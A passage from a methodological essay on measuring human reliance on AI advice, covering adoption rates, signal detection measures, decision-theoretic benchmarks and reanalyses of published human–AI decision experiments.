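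Fogliato and colleagues conclude that answering first reduced agreement with both right and wrong advice. On the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least about the truth, agreement with right advice fell from 96% to 94%, and agreement with wrong advice fell from 38% to 34%. The drop for wrong advice is no larger than its standard error. But when the AI correctly flagged one of these findings, the radiologists who answered first agreed more often, missing it 8% of the time compared with 11% for the others.

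The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and 65 of those changes were towards the AI. They switched in about 5% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of delay in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They had 86 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's prediction on the screen, and 40 under a conditional rule. Under that rule, participants answered first, and if the AI's prediction contradicted their answer, they saw it and answered again. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

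| Share of all trials | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person follows wrong advice on the screen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Person makes the AI's mistake before seeing any advice | cannot be separated | 1.92% |
| Final answer is right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, both rates were lower with the delay. But the drop in over-reliance is misleading, because the 2.12% without the delay includes mistakes that participants would have shared with the AI anyway, while the 0.90% with the delay excludes them. When those mistakes are included in both conditions, participants matched wrong predictions in 2.12% of trials without the delay and 2.82% with it.

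Kokje and colleagues also report that participants followed the advice less when it came after a disagreement. This comparison covers only trials on which participants saw advice. When advice was shown from the start, participants saw it on every trial and agreed with the AI on 89% of them. Under the conditional rule, they saw it only after an initial disagreement and switched on 43.6% of those trials. The comparison is therefore between an agreement rate and a switch rate. Over all trials, final agreement was higher under the conditional rule, at 91.3%, and Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that the order reverses when first answers are counted.

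The trade-off in the abstract better fits another of their experiments, in which 80 people could request advice and did so on 26.5% of trials. They were slightly less accurate than with automatic advice when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

Asking for a first attempt can also make people use an AI more. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of generative AI with 130 participants, those who had to try on their own first sent the system more prompts than those who had its help from the start. They also performed better than both that group and people with no AI.

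### The implied adoption rate

A control group that judges the same cases without advice provides an estimate of unaided agreement. Call this *u*, and call the agreement fraction of the people who see the advice *a*. Let *s* be the fraction of disagreements on which people adopt the advice. If the two groups are alike and nobody moves away from the advice, the earlier breakdown of the agreement fraction becomes:

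*a* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*

Solving for *s* gives the implied adoption rate:

*implied adoption rate* = (*a* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it replaces the agreement expected from label frequencies with the agreement that people actually reach unaided. In the worked example, it recovers the rates that earlier sections calculated from initial decisions:

| Trials | Unaided agreement | Aided agreement | Implied adoption rate |
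|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 74% | 83.6% | 9.6/26 = 36.9% |
| 900 with right advice | 80% | 88% | 8/20 = 40% |
| 100 with wrong advice | 20% | 44% | 24/80 = 30% |

The first result is the switch fraction, the second is RAIR, and the third is 1 minus RSR. To get the last two, researchers need to calculate the control group's agreement rate separately for right and wrong advice instead of using the overall 74% for both.

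### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula depends on the control and advised groups being equally skilled. Suppose the controls in the worked example are right 75% of the time instead of 80%. They would match the advice on 70% of trials, and the implied adoption rate would rise by more than eight points, from 36.9% to 45.3% (13.6/30). Random assignment prevents systematic gaps in skill, but small groups can still differ by chance.

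Both groups must also judge the same cases, so the formula can't be applied directly when people choose whether to see advice, as in the on-demand experiment by Kokje and colleagues. People presumably ask for advice on cases they find hard, so their agreement on those cases has to be compared with a control group's answers to the same cases. Even then, the control group would include people who would not have asked for advice.

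The formula also assumes that advice never pushes people away from the recommended answer. Someone who distrusts an AI might choose "malignant" because it recommended "benign", when they would have chosen "benign" alone. Suppose this happens on 20 of the 740 trials in the worked example on which the person would otherwise agree with the AI. Aided agreement falls from 83.6% to 81.6%, and the implied adoption rate falls to 7.6/26, or 29.2%, even though the person still adopts the advice on 36.9% of the disagreements.

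With comparable groups and the same cases, the implied rate is therefore a minimum. The gap between it and the true rate depends on how often people would have agreed with the aid anyway. In the worked example, each 1% of those agreements that people abandon lowers the estimate by about 2.8 percentage points. If the person and the aid were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the same 1% would lower it by 9.5 points.

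### An early comparison with unaided errors

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) published the figures needed for this calculation in *Misplaced Trust* but didn't calculate an adoption rate. Their 175 participants told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed more people. Each participant answered some questions without advice and others with a recommendation from a real image-recognition model, sometimes with videos explaining the system. The researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong, and randomly assigned the type of help to each group of questions.

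Without advice, participants' answers matched the hidden recommendations about half the time, which is expected when half of the recommendations are wrong and people are equally accurate on the questions with right and wrong recommendations. With advice, their answers matched on 84.4% of the animal questions and 77.5% of the crowd questions. The table shows the results separately for right and wrong recommendations, along with the implied adoption rates.

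| Task and recommendation | Matches without advice | Matches with advice | Implied adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, right | 59.4% | 90.7% | 77% |
| Animals, wrong | 42.0% | 78.1% | 62% |
| Crowds, right | 72.3% | 90.4% | 65% |
| Crowds, wrong | 28.6% | 64.6% | 50% |

Each question had two options, so matching a wrong recommendation was the same as making an error. On the animal questions, participants made errors on 78.1% of trials with wrong advice, compared with 42% on the same questions without advice. The wrong recommendations therefore raised the error rate by 36.1 percentage points.

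The increase on the crowd questions was almost the same, at 36 points, and Suresh and colleagues describe the two effects as approximately equal. But participants were better at comparing crowds, so there were more right answers for wrong advice to overturn. It overturned about half of them, compared with 62% on the animal questions.

### Adoption with and without a first answer

The same formula can show whether asking for an initial answer before showing advice changed reliance in the two experiments on timing. Both experiments have groups that saw advice from the start, and the initial answers from their other conditions can stand in for a control group.

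In the face-matching experiment, the first answers matched the AI's prediction on 89.4% of trials where the AI was right and 25.6% of trials where it was wrong. The first column of rates below combines these figures with the agreement of participants who saw the advice from the start. The second column shows the switches that Kokje and colleagues observed directly.

| Prediction | Implied adoption, advice from the start | Observed switching, advice after a disagreement |
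|---|---|---|
| Right | 43% | 59% |
| Wrong | 4% | 16% |
| All | 29% | 44% |

Participants apparently adopted the advice more often when they answered first. The rate for wrong advice is very uncertain because each condition included only 258 trials with wrong predictions. Participants' answers matched the wrong prediction in about 73 of these trials when the advice was on the screen, and their first answers matched it in about 66, so the 4% estimate depends on a difference of about seven trials.

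The second-look corrections described earlier could explain part of the difference between the columns. Participants' first answers were wrong on 64% of the pairs that the conditional rule made them reconsider, whereas people who saw the advice from the start answered only once.

The radiologists responded in the opposite way. The eight who answered first must have matched the AI on about 88.4% of findings before they saw its output. If the other eleven would have matched it equally often unaided, their 91% agreement implies that they adopted the AI's answer on about 22% of disagreements, compared with 5% for those who answered first. The published agreement figures each have a standard error of one percentage point, so the 22% could plausibly be close to zero or above 40%.

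The effort of revising an answer may explain why the two experiments differ. Kokje and colleagues' software reopened a single judgment and notified the participant that the AI's answer was different. Fogliato and colleagues had radiologists return to a finished form with 33 entries and decide which ones to reconsider. Experts may also be more attached to their first answers than online participants looking at strangers' faces. Whatever the cause, researchers can't assume that a sequential protocol always lowers reliance, or correct for its effect by adding a fixed amount.

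### Ten datasets with different designs

Julian Berger and colleagues combined direct counts with control-group estimates in *Beyond AI advice*. They pooled ten datasets with 41,809 yes/no judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Six datasets allowed direct counts. The other four had separate groups with and without advice, so the researchers calculated the implied adoption rate for each case and averaged the results.

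People and the AI disagreed on about 33% of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The paper also uses these rates in a signal detection model of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

The study mainly tested a different way of combining judgments, in which a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks ties. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, about twice the rate at which advised people adopted its answer. But they rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. People who already have a view appear to be much harder to sway than a fresh judge, whether the AI is right or wrong.

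The 34% and 80% figures combine several kinds of evidence. Three of the six datasets with direct counts came from standard sequential protocols. In the other three, doctors diagnosed the cases without advice and then again later with it. For the two colonoscopy datasets, at least two weeks passed between the readings. As in the pathology study, some diagnoses would have changed on a second reading even without advice, so these datasets probably overstate adoption of both right and wrong answers.

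In the news dataset, participants judged headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT. The fact-checks were "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original study in counting "unsure" as a wrong answer. By their description, 13 of the 19 headlines on which the AI counts as wrong are cases of this kind. A participant who read an "unsure" fact-check and believed the headline would count as resisting wrong advice, although the AI had not recommended disbelieving it. This coding probably raises the 80% figure.

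### Setting rates to zero

Calculating adoption separately for each case creates two further problems. If everyone in the control group matches the advice, the formula divides by zero. If the advised group matches it less often than the control group, the rate is negative. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero in both situations.

Setting an undefined rate to zero lowers the average. The rate is undefined when all the controls agree with the AI. Such a case gives no evidence about how people respond to disagreement, but the rule treats it as if everyone had rejected the advice. Setting a negative rate to zero raises the average, because it replaces a negative value with a higher one. The invented cases below show both effects.

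| Case | Unaided agreement | Aided agreement | Implied adoption rate | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 76% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 76% | −20% | 0% |

Leaving out case A and keeping the negative rate for case D gives an average of 20%. Counting A as zero instead lowers the average to 15%, while leaving A out and setting D to zero raises it to 26.7%. Setting both to zero gives 20% again, but the two effects won't usually cancel.

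Berger and colleagues also set rates above 1 to zero and interpret them as movement away from the advice. The formula can't produce such a rate, because aided agreement can't exceed 100%. A rate above 1 could arise only if they ignored the direction of the change, and then smaller movements away from the advice would give rates between 0 and 1 and count as adoption. They also mention negative changes, so they probably accounted for direction and the rule for rates above 1 never applies.

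The rule has a larger effect when few people judge each case. In the dataset of hotel reviews, about five people judged each review without advice, and they were right only 51% of the time. Suppose five people judge a review without advice, five others judge it with advice, and anyone unaided matches the AI half the time. Even if the advised group ignored the AI completely, it would often match the AI more than the control group did, just by luck. The rule keeps these positive results and sets the negative ones to zero, so the expected average is 19% instead of 0%.

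| True adoption rate | Expected average under the rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 80% | 75% |

The rule thus raises low rates and lowers high ones, which makes people's responses to right and wrong advice look more alike than they are. Undefined rates probably add to this distortion, since a control group is more likely to agree unanimously with an AI that is right. But the other three datasets with separate groups had about 90 or more people judging each case, so chance affects their rates much less. The effect on the pooled 34% and 80% is probably modest.

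Researchers can avoid most of the problem by averaging agreement across cases first and then applying the formula once. In the four invented cases, average agreement is 80% without advice and 85% with it, so the implied adoption rate is 5/20, or 25%. Case A then adds nothing to the numerator or denominator, and case D counts with its negative sign.

### Estimates without a control group

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated the influence of the AI's flags by comparing findings just below and just above the 60% threshold. A finding with an AI probability of 59% should be much like one with a probability of 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists marked findings much more often just above the threshold than just below it, that would suggest they were following the flags. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 points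 for those who answered before seeing them.

The 11-point jump is puzzling because the radiologists who answered first added a finding after seeing a flag only 47 times, out of about 1,160 flagged findings. Unless most of those additions fell just above the threshold, the flags can't explain the whole jump. Findings above the threshold may have been easier to see, or the fitted curve may have exaggerated the difference. If the same thing happened in the other group, the flags account for closer to 13 points of that group's 24-point jump.

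A statistical model can also estimate the missing answers. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) first models how people decide without AI assistance and then treats the assistance as a change to that model. The first model predicts how people would have answered each case alone, but any error in the prediction carries over into the estimate of reliance. If such a model put unaided agreement in the worked example at 76% instead of 74%, the implied adoption rate would fall from 36.9% to 31.7%.

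## How much switching would have been right

In the worked example, the aid contradicts the person on 260 trials and is right on 180 of them. The person switches 96 times, 72 of them for the better. Whether 96 switches is too many or too few depends on how other responses to the same 260 disagreements would have turned out.

| Response to the disagreements | Switch fraction | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
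|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Switch at random, at the observed rate | 36.9% | 66.5 | 29.5 | 83.7% |
| Observed behaviour | 36.9% | 72 | 24 | 84.8% |
| Always switch | 100% | 180 | 80 | 90% |
| Switch only to right advice | 69.2% | 180 | 0 | 98% |

Someone who always switches makes 100 errors, compared with 152 for the person in the worked example, which improves accuracy by more than five percentage points. However, they do worse on every measure of switching to a wrong answer. They give up all 80 of the right answers that the aid contradicts, instead of 24. The rate per trial rises from 2.4% to 8%, and the share of switches that are mistakes rises from 25% to 31%. A study that reported only these measures would rank this person last, despite their higher accuracy.

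Advice raises accuracy by 4.8 points. Switching on 96 disagreements chosen at random would have raised it by 3.7 points (the random row), so the person's own judgment of the advice contributes only 1.1 points.

With two options, exactly one of the person and the aid is right in every disagreement, so switching at random raises accuracy whenever the aid is right in more than half of them. Here it is right in 69%. Switching in a random 69% of disagreements gives an accuracy of 86.9%, below the 90% from always switching. A switch fraction of 69% is ideal only for someone who knows which 180 cases to switch on.

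With the less accurate aid from earlier sections, which is right 60% of the time, the same person gains 48 right answers and loses 96. Their accuracy falls to 75.2%, so they would do better to ignore the aid. They therefore switch too rarely with one aid and too often with the other, although their switch fraction is nearly the same with both.

### Willingness and discrimination

In the worked example, a person could do better by switching more often or by choosing more carefully when to switch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, measures the two separately.

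Suppose that in each disagreement the person finds the aid's answer more or less convincing, and switches when it is convincing enough. If they can tell right advice from wrong at all, they will find the aid's answer more convincing on average when it is right. In the standard model, how convincing the answers seem follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of discrimination. The *criterion*, *c*, is the point at which the person starts switching, measured from midway between the peaks.

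Researchers can't observe the impressions, but they can calculate both quantities from two adoption rates. Adopting right advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z* is 0 for 50%, −0.25 for 40% and −0.52 for 30%. In the worked example:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = −0.25 + 0.52 = 0.27

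*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] = 0.39

A *d′* of 0 means the person adopts right and wrong advice equally often. With a *d′* of 1 and a neutral criterion of 0, they would adopt 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. A positive criterion means they are reluctant to switch, and a negative criterion means they switch readily. The person in the worked example is both reluctant to switch and poor at telling right advice from wrong.

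The next table keeps *d′* at 0.27 and changes only the criterion.

| Criterion | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Accuracy, aid 90% right | Accuracy, aid 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 13% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| 0.39 (observed) | 40% | 30% | 84.8% | 75.2% |
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 86.4% | 72.4% |
| −1 | 87% | 81% | 89.2% | 64.7% |

A person this poor at telling right advice from wrong does best by almost always switching with the better aid and almost never switching with the worse one. Someone as reluctant to switch as the person in the example would need a *d′* of about 1.4 to reach 90% with the better aid, and would then adopt 62% of right advice and 14% of wrong advice.

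A person with a *d′* of 0.27 can still be good at the task. Someone who says yes on 80% of yes cases and 20% of no cases has a *d′* of 1.68 for the task itself. But they have already used that skill to give their first answer, and in most disagreements that answer was wrong. An equally skilled colleague who judged the same disagreements for the first time, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would side with the aid on 80% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

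### Advised people and tiebreakers

*Beyond AI advice* uses this model to compare people who receive advice with the arrangement described earlier, in which a second person who hasn't seen the aid's answer settles disagreements. If *p* is the aid's accuracy, *q* the person's, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then:

*accuracy with advice* = *p·q* + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*p·H*

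The formula assumes that errors are independent and that people never change an answer when the aid agrees with it. For the tiebreaker, *q* replaces both *H* and 1 − *F*. In the worked example, accuracy is 84.8% with advice, while an equally skilled tiebreaker raises it to 92.8%, higher than always following the aid.

Berger and colleagues calculated *d′* and *c* for each of their datasets and used the formulas to predict which arrangement would be more accurate. They were right in 37 of 41 comparisons, which included conditions with explanations and groups with different skill levels. This test is weaker than it sounds because the model takes the adoption rates from the same data, and those rates almost determine the accuracy of advised people.

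The datasets differ in what held people back. People who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have matched or beaten the tiebreakers just by taking more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral. Only a large improvement in discrimination would have let them match the tiebreakers. Explanations had no consistent effect on criterion or discrimination. Less skilled people did not take more advice than skilled ones, although they had more to gain from it.

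Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and also take too little of it. The pooled adoption rates suggest that reluctance matters more, though the abstract mentions only poor discrimination. Advised people adopted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, while the tiebreakers' rates were 71% and 53%. The two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* of 0.43 for advised people and 0.48 for tiebreakers), but the tiebreakers were far more willing to side with the AI (criterion of −0.31, compared with 0.63). If advised people had kept their *d′* but shared the tiebreakers' criterion, they would have adopted 70% of right advice and 54% of wrong advice, nearly matching the tiebreakers. These are averages over ten very different datasets, so the balance could differ within any one of them.

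### What a rational person would do

People can't be expected to switch only when the advice is right, since a case may contain no clue that the aid is wrong. A fairer standard is the best anyone could do with the information available. Ziyang Guo and colleagues define such a standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

The usual way of counting over-reliance can conflict with what a team's accuracy suggests. Teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who label each error by whether the advice was right often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on the AI too much. The worked example shows the same pattern, with a final accuracy between the person's 80% and the aid's 90% and a traditional over-reliance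 rate of 44%.

In this framework, the *reliance level* is the switch fraction expressed as a probability. The *appropriate reliance level* is how often a rational decision-maker would choose the aid's answer over the person's when the two disagree. This decision-maker sees the case and both recommendations, and knows how often each party is right on cases like this one. People over-rely on the aid if their reliance level is above the appropriate level and under-rely if it is below.

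To see how this works, suppose that 200 of the 260 disagreements in the worked example concern clear scans and 60 concern scans blurred by a metal implant. The aid is right on 170 of the 200 clear scans but only 10 of the 60 blurred ones. A rational decision-maker who knew this would side with the aid on clear scans and with the person on blurred ones. The framework compares four levels of performance:

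| Quantity | How the decision-maker chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follows whichever party is more accurate overall | 90% |
| Rational benchmark | Makes the best choice on each kind of case | 94% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Makes the best choices possible with only 96 switches | 86.7% |
| Behavioural performance | Behaves as observed | 84.8% |

The appropriate reliance level is 200/260, or 77%, so the person, at 37%, under-relies. The last three rows divide the shortfall of 9.2 points into two parts. Switching too rarely accounts for 7.3 points (94% − 86.7%), which is the *reliance loss*. Switching on the wrong cases accounts for 1.9 points (86.7% − 84.8%), which is the *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 4 points, which gives 1.82 and 0.48. That gap is the most that combining the person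 and the aid could gain over using the better one alone.

Under this standard, whether a decision is right depends on what the person could have known when they made it. Siding with the aid on a clear scan is right even on the 30 occasions when the aid turns out to be wrong. The standard also distinguishes switching on an even chance from switching against strong evidence, which a count of right and wrong answers does not.

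The main difficulty is working out how much a case reveals about whether the person or the aid is right, since each hotel review or medical scan may be unique. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound on how well a rational decision-maker could do. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as the whole truth. If every case is unique, this means assuming that the rational decision-maker always knows who is right. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group.

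The choice of bound changes the results even when the behaviour is the same. Under the upper bound, the benchmark in the worked example is 98%, the reliance loss is 8.4 points and the discrimination loss is 4.8 points, two and a half times as much as before. The appropriate reliance level falls from 77% to 69%. For someone who knew only the overall accuracies, it would be 100%. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main analyses and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

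### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed experiments including Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, in which the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate. They found that always following the AI would have been more accurate than the participants were in every condition they examined, and that even the rational benchmark was only slightly better than the AI alone.

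If errors are independent, people and the AI disagree on 49% of the reviews, and the AI is right in 87% of those disagreements. A person who always switched to the AI's answer would be 87% accurate, and one who knew whom to believe in every disagreement would reach only 93.6%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. It can still test whether people recognise that they should defer to the AI.

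Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw a heatmap, which marks the words that influenced the AI, with participants who learned the AI's overall accuracy. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller among those who knew the accuracy. Judging by the comparisons with tiebreakers in *Beyond AI advice*, the group that knew the accuracy did about two points better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize the reviews on which the AI was more reliable than they were. This explanation seems doubtful, because a single figure for all reviews gives no reason to trust the AI more on one review than on another. It would be more likely to make people switch more often in general.

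The framework's most useful result comes from Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people relied on it more than a rational decision-maker would have, but find that this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If so, lowering trust in the AI overall would have achieved little, and participants needed help recognising the questions on which it was likely to fail.

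Those questions had four options, but the framework lets the rational decision-maker choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. A participant could therefore exceed the resulting benchmark by rejecting both answers when they were wrong and finding the right one among the remaining options, although Guo and colleagues say that no participant's expected performance can exceed it.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level does leave it out, because Guo and colleagues designed it to count only how often people choose the AI's answer. But in their framework, the rational decision-maker rejects advice that is probably wrong, which lowers the appropriate reliance level, and a person who fails to reject such advice has a larger discrimination loss. The objection therefore applies to a study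 that borrows the definition and reports only the reliance level, but not to the whole framework.

### How agreement limits accuracy

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out what researchers can infer from the agreement fraction, which they call adherence, in a study without initial decisions. They consider yes/no tasks and an aid that is right more than half the time.

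Accuracy can vary widely at the same level of adherence. Suppose the aid is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it on 7. If they follow only the right recommendations, they get all 10 cases right. If they follow all 3 wrong recommendations and override 3 right ones, they get only 4 cases right.

The range also sets the minimum adherence needed to beat the aid. An aid that is right on 90% of 1,000 cases makes 100 errors. Someone who overrides it more than 200 times will have overridden more right recommendations than wrong ones, so they will be less accurate than the aid, however good their judgment. Adherence must therefore exceed 80%. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, it must exceed 40%. In the worked example, the person's adherence of 83.6% is high enough that they could have beaten the aid, but 108 of their 164 overrides rejected correct advice, so they were less accurate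 than the aid.

If people can't tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy rises in a straight line with adherence:

*expected accuracy* = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × adherence

People who can't tell right advice from wrong do best by following a fairly good aid every time. An intervention can therefore make them more accurate just by getting them to follow the aid more often. It can also help them choose which advice to follow, making them more accurate than their rate of adherence alone would predict. Schoeffer and colleagues give an invented example with an aid that is right 70% of the time. People start with 50% adherence and 50% accuracy. One explanation lowers adherence to 30%, and all the advice people follow is right. Another raises adherence to 90%, and all the advice people override is right. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so the two explanations would look equally good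 in a study that measured only accuracy.

Schoeffer and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which an AI was right on about 67% of cases. Participants with fixed explanations followed it on 85.9% of cases and were right on 61.5%. Those with interactive explanations followed it on 87.9% and were right on 60.7%. People who followed the AI equally often but at random would be expected to be right on 62.5% and 63.2% of cases, respectively, so both groups did slightly worse than that.

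The paper also proposes a measure of the quality of reliance, *Q*, which is 0 at the bottom of the range of possible accuracies and 1 at the top. Because *Q* does not use people's initial decisions, it also reflects their own skill at the task. In the worked example, the possible range at 83.6% adherence is 73.6% to 93.6%, so the observed accuracy of 84.8% gives a *Q* of 0.56. If the person ignored the aid, adherence would be 74%, the range 64% to 84%, and *Q* 0.80. *Q* therefore falls when the person starts using advice that makes them more accurate.

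Schoeffer and colleagues also say that *Q* doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, and so allows comparisons between studies. But the formula for *Q* includes that accuracy. If the person in the worked example responds the same way to the aid that is right 60% of the time, *Q* rises from 0.56 to 0.76.

The two frameworks give similar results when people answer before seeing the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, and Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed one on classifying images. In both experiments, people who answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were somewhat worse at choosing which advice to follow.

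### More agreement without better discrimination

These ideas apply to a recent experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They had advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical details. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the details, some also saw explanations, and some saw both.

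Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to cause an error as to correct one. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the trials, overriding at random would have been three times as likely to cause an error as to correct one. Participants were therefore somewhat better than chance at choosing what to override, but they still overrode far too often to match the AI's accuracy.

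| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The richest display raised accuracy by 5.1 points over the plainest. Adherence rose from 64.9% to 74.1%, which alone would add 4.6 points under the linear relation between adherence and accuracy from Schoeffer and colleagues. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from following the AI more often. The researchers reach the same conclusion after finding no significant difference in how the displays affected responses to right and wrong advice. Each condition had only 240 trials with wrong advice, so the test could have missed a modest change in how well participants told right advice from wrong.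 A participant who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant in any condition.

The separate verdicts mainly reassured people. When the verdicts from the photographs and the details matched, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0%, compared with 70.8% without them) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the two verdicts matched, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right. In other settings a match might be evidence, and people who trusted the advice more when the verdicts matched would then be better at telling right advice from wrong.

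Because these rates cover all trials and not only disagreements, they can't be compared with the 40% and 30% of the worked example.

### When some errors cost more

Everything so far treats all errors as equally bad. Experiments usually do the same by paying participants a fixed amount for each right answer. In medicine, a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm, and this can change how much switching is right.

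Suppose the cases in the worked example are scans, and half of them have a tumour. Suppose also that the person and the aid are each as likely to err on a scan with a tumour as on one without. In 130 of the disagreements, the aid's answer is malignant and the person's is benign, and 90 of these scans have a tumour. In the other 130, the aid's answer is benign and the person's is malignant, and 40 have a tumour. One possible policy is to switch to the aid's answer whenever it is malignant and never when it is benign.

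| Policy | Switch fraction | Missed tumours | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | 36.9% | 76 | 76 | 84.8% |
| Always switch | 100% | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Switch only when the aid says malignant | 50% | 10 | 140 | 85% |

If a missed tumour is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, switching only from "no tumour" to "tumour" is better than always switching, despite its lower accuracy. The right switch rate is then 100% in that direction and 0% in the other, which a single overall rate would hide. The framework of Guo and colleagues can handle such cases because it scores decisions by their payoff, but researchers have to base the payoffs on the real consequences of each error instead of the experiment's payment scheme.

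How bad an error is can also depend on how it comes about. A hospital might consider it worse for a doctor to be talked out of a right diagnosis than to stick with a wrong one, perhaps because it worries about its doctors' confidence or its own liability. In the worked example, always switching is best if losing a right answer is less than 1.9 times as bad as keeping a wrong one. Between 1.9 and 3 times, the observed behaviour is better than either always or never switching. Above 3 times, never switching is best.

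Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores, a family of measures from machine learning, to weight the two kinds of error. The standard F1 score weights following wrong advice and overriding right advice equally, while F0.5 penalises following wrong advice more heavily. Always switching scores higher than the observed behaviour on F1 (0.95 against 0.91) but lower on F0.5 (0.92 against 0.93). Like traditional over-reliance, these scores count the 20 shared errors.

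## Comparing rates when disagreements are few

If the person in the worked example judges 40 cases instead of 1,000, they will disagree with the aid on about 10, and the aid will be right in about seven of those and wrong in about three. Many experiments give each participant 40 cases or fewer, so a rate that covers only disagreements is based on a few trials per person.

The standard error of a proportion shows roughly how far an observed rate is likely to fall from the true one. It is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of trials. With a true switch fraction of 36.9% and 10.4 disagreements, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so a person could easily score 20% or 50%. For the share of right answers given up for wrong advice, it is about 26 points. With three such trials, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

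Researchers can make up for having few disagreements by recruiting more people. Suppose people's true rates differ with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a study compares two groups who judge 40 cases each. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise, the study needs about 95 people per group if it measures the switch fraction, and about 180 per group if it measures the share of right answers given up.

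Sample-size calculations often hide this difference because they express the effect in standard deviations. He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 participants to detect a "moderate" effect, which for two equal groups means half a standard deviation. Their participants answered two batches of six questions. The AI was wrong on two questions in each batch, so each person's RSR for a batch was based on at most two trials. The standard deviation of RSR was between 0.43 and 0.48. Half a standard deviation was about 22 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only a very large change in how people handled wrong advice.

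*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports its detectable effects in percentage points instead. With 240 participants, the study could detect a difference in accuracy of 3.7 points between two halves of the sample and 5.9 points between two single conditions. Showing the AI's separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which the researchers treat as inconclusive because it is below the 3.7-point threshold.

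### People with nothing to count

Some people never have a right answer contradicted by wrong advice, so calculating their RSR would mean dividing by zero. In the worked example, wrong advice contradicts a right answer in 8% of trials. If these trials come up at random, about 4% of people will have none in 40 trials, and about 19% will have none in 20. Researchers can leave these people out or give them a score, often zero.

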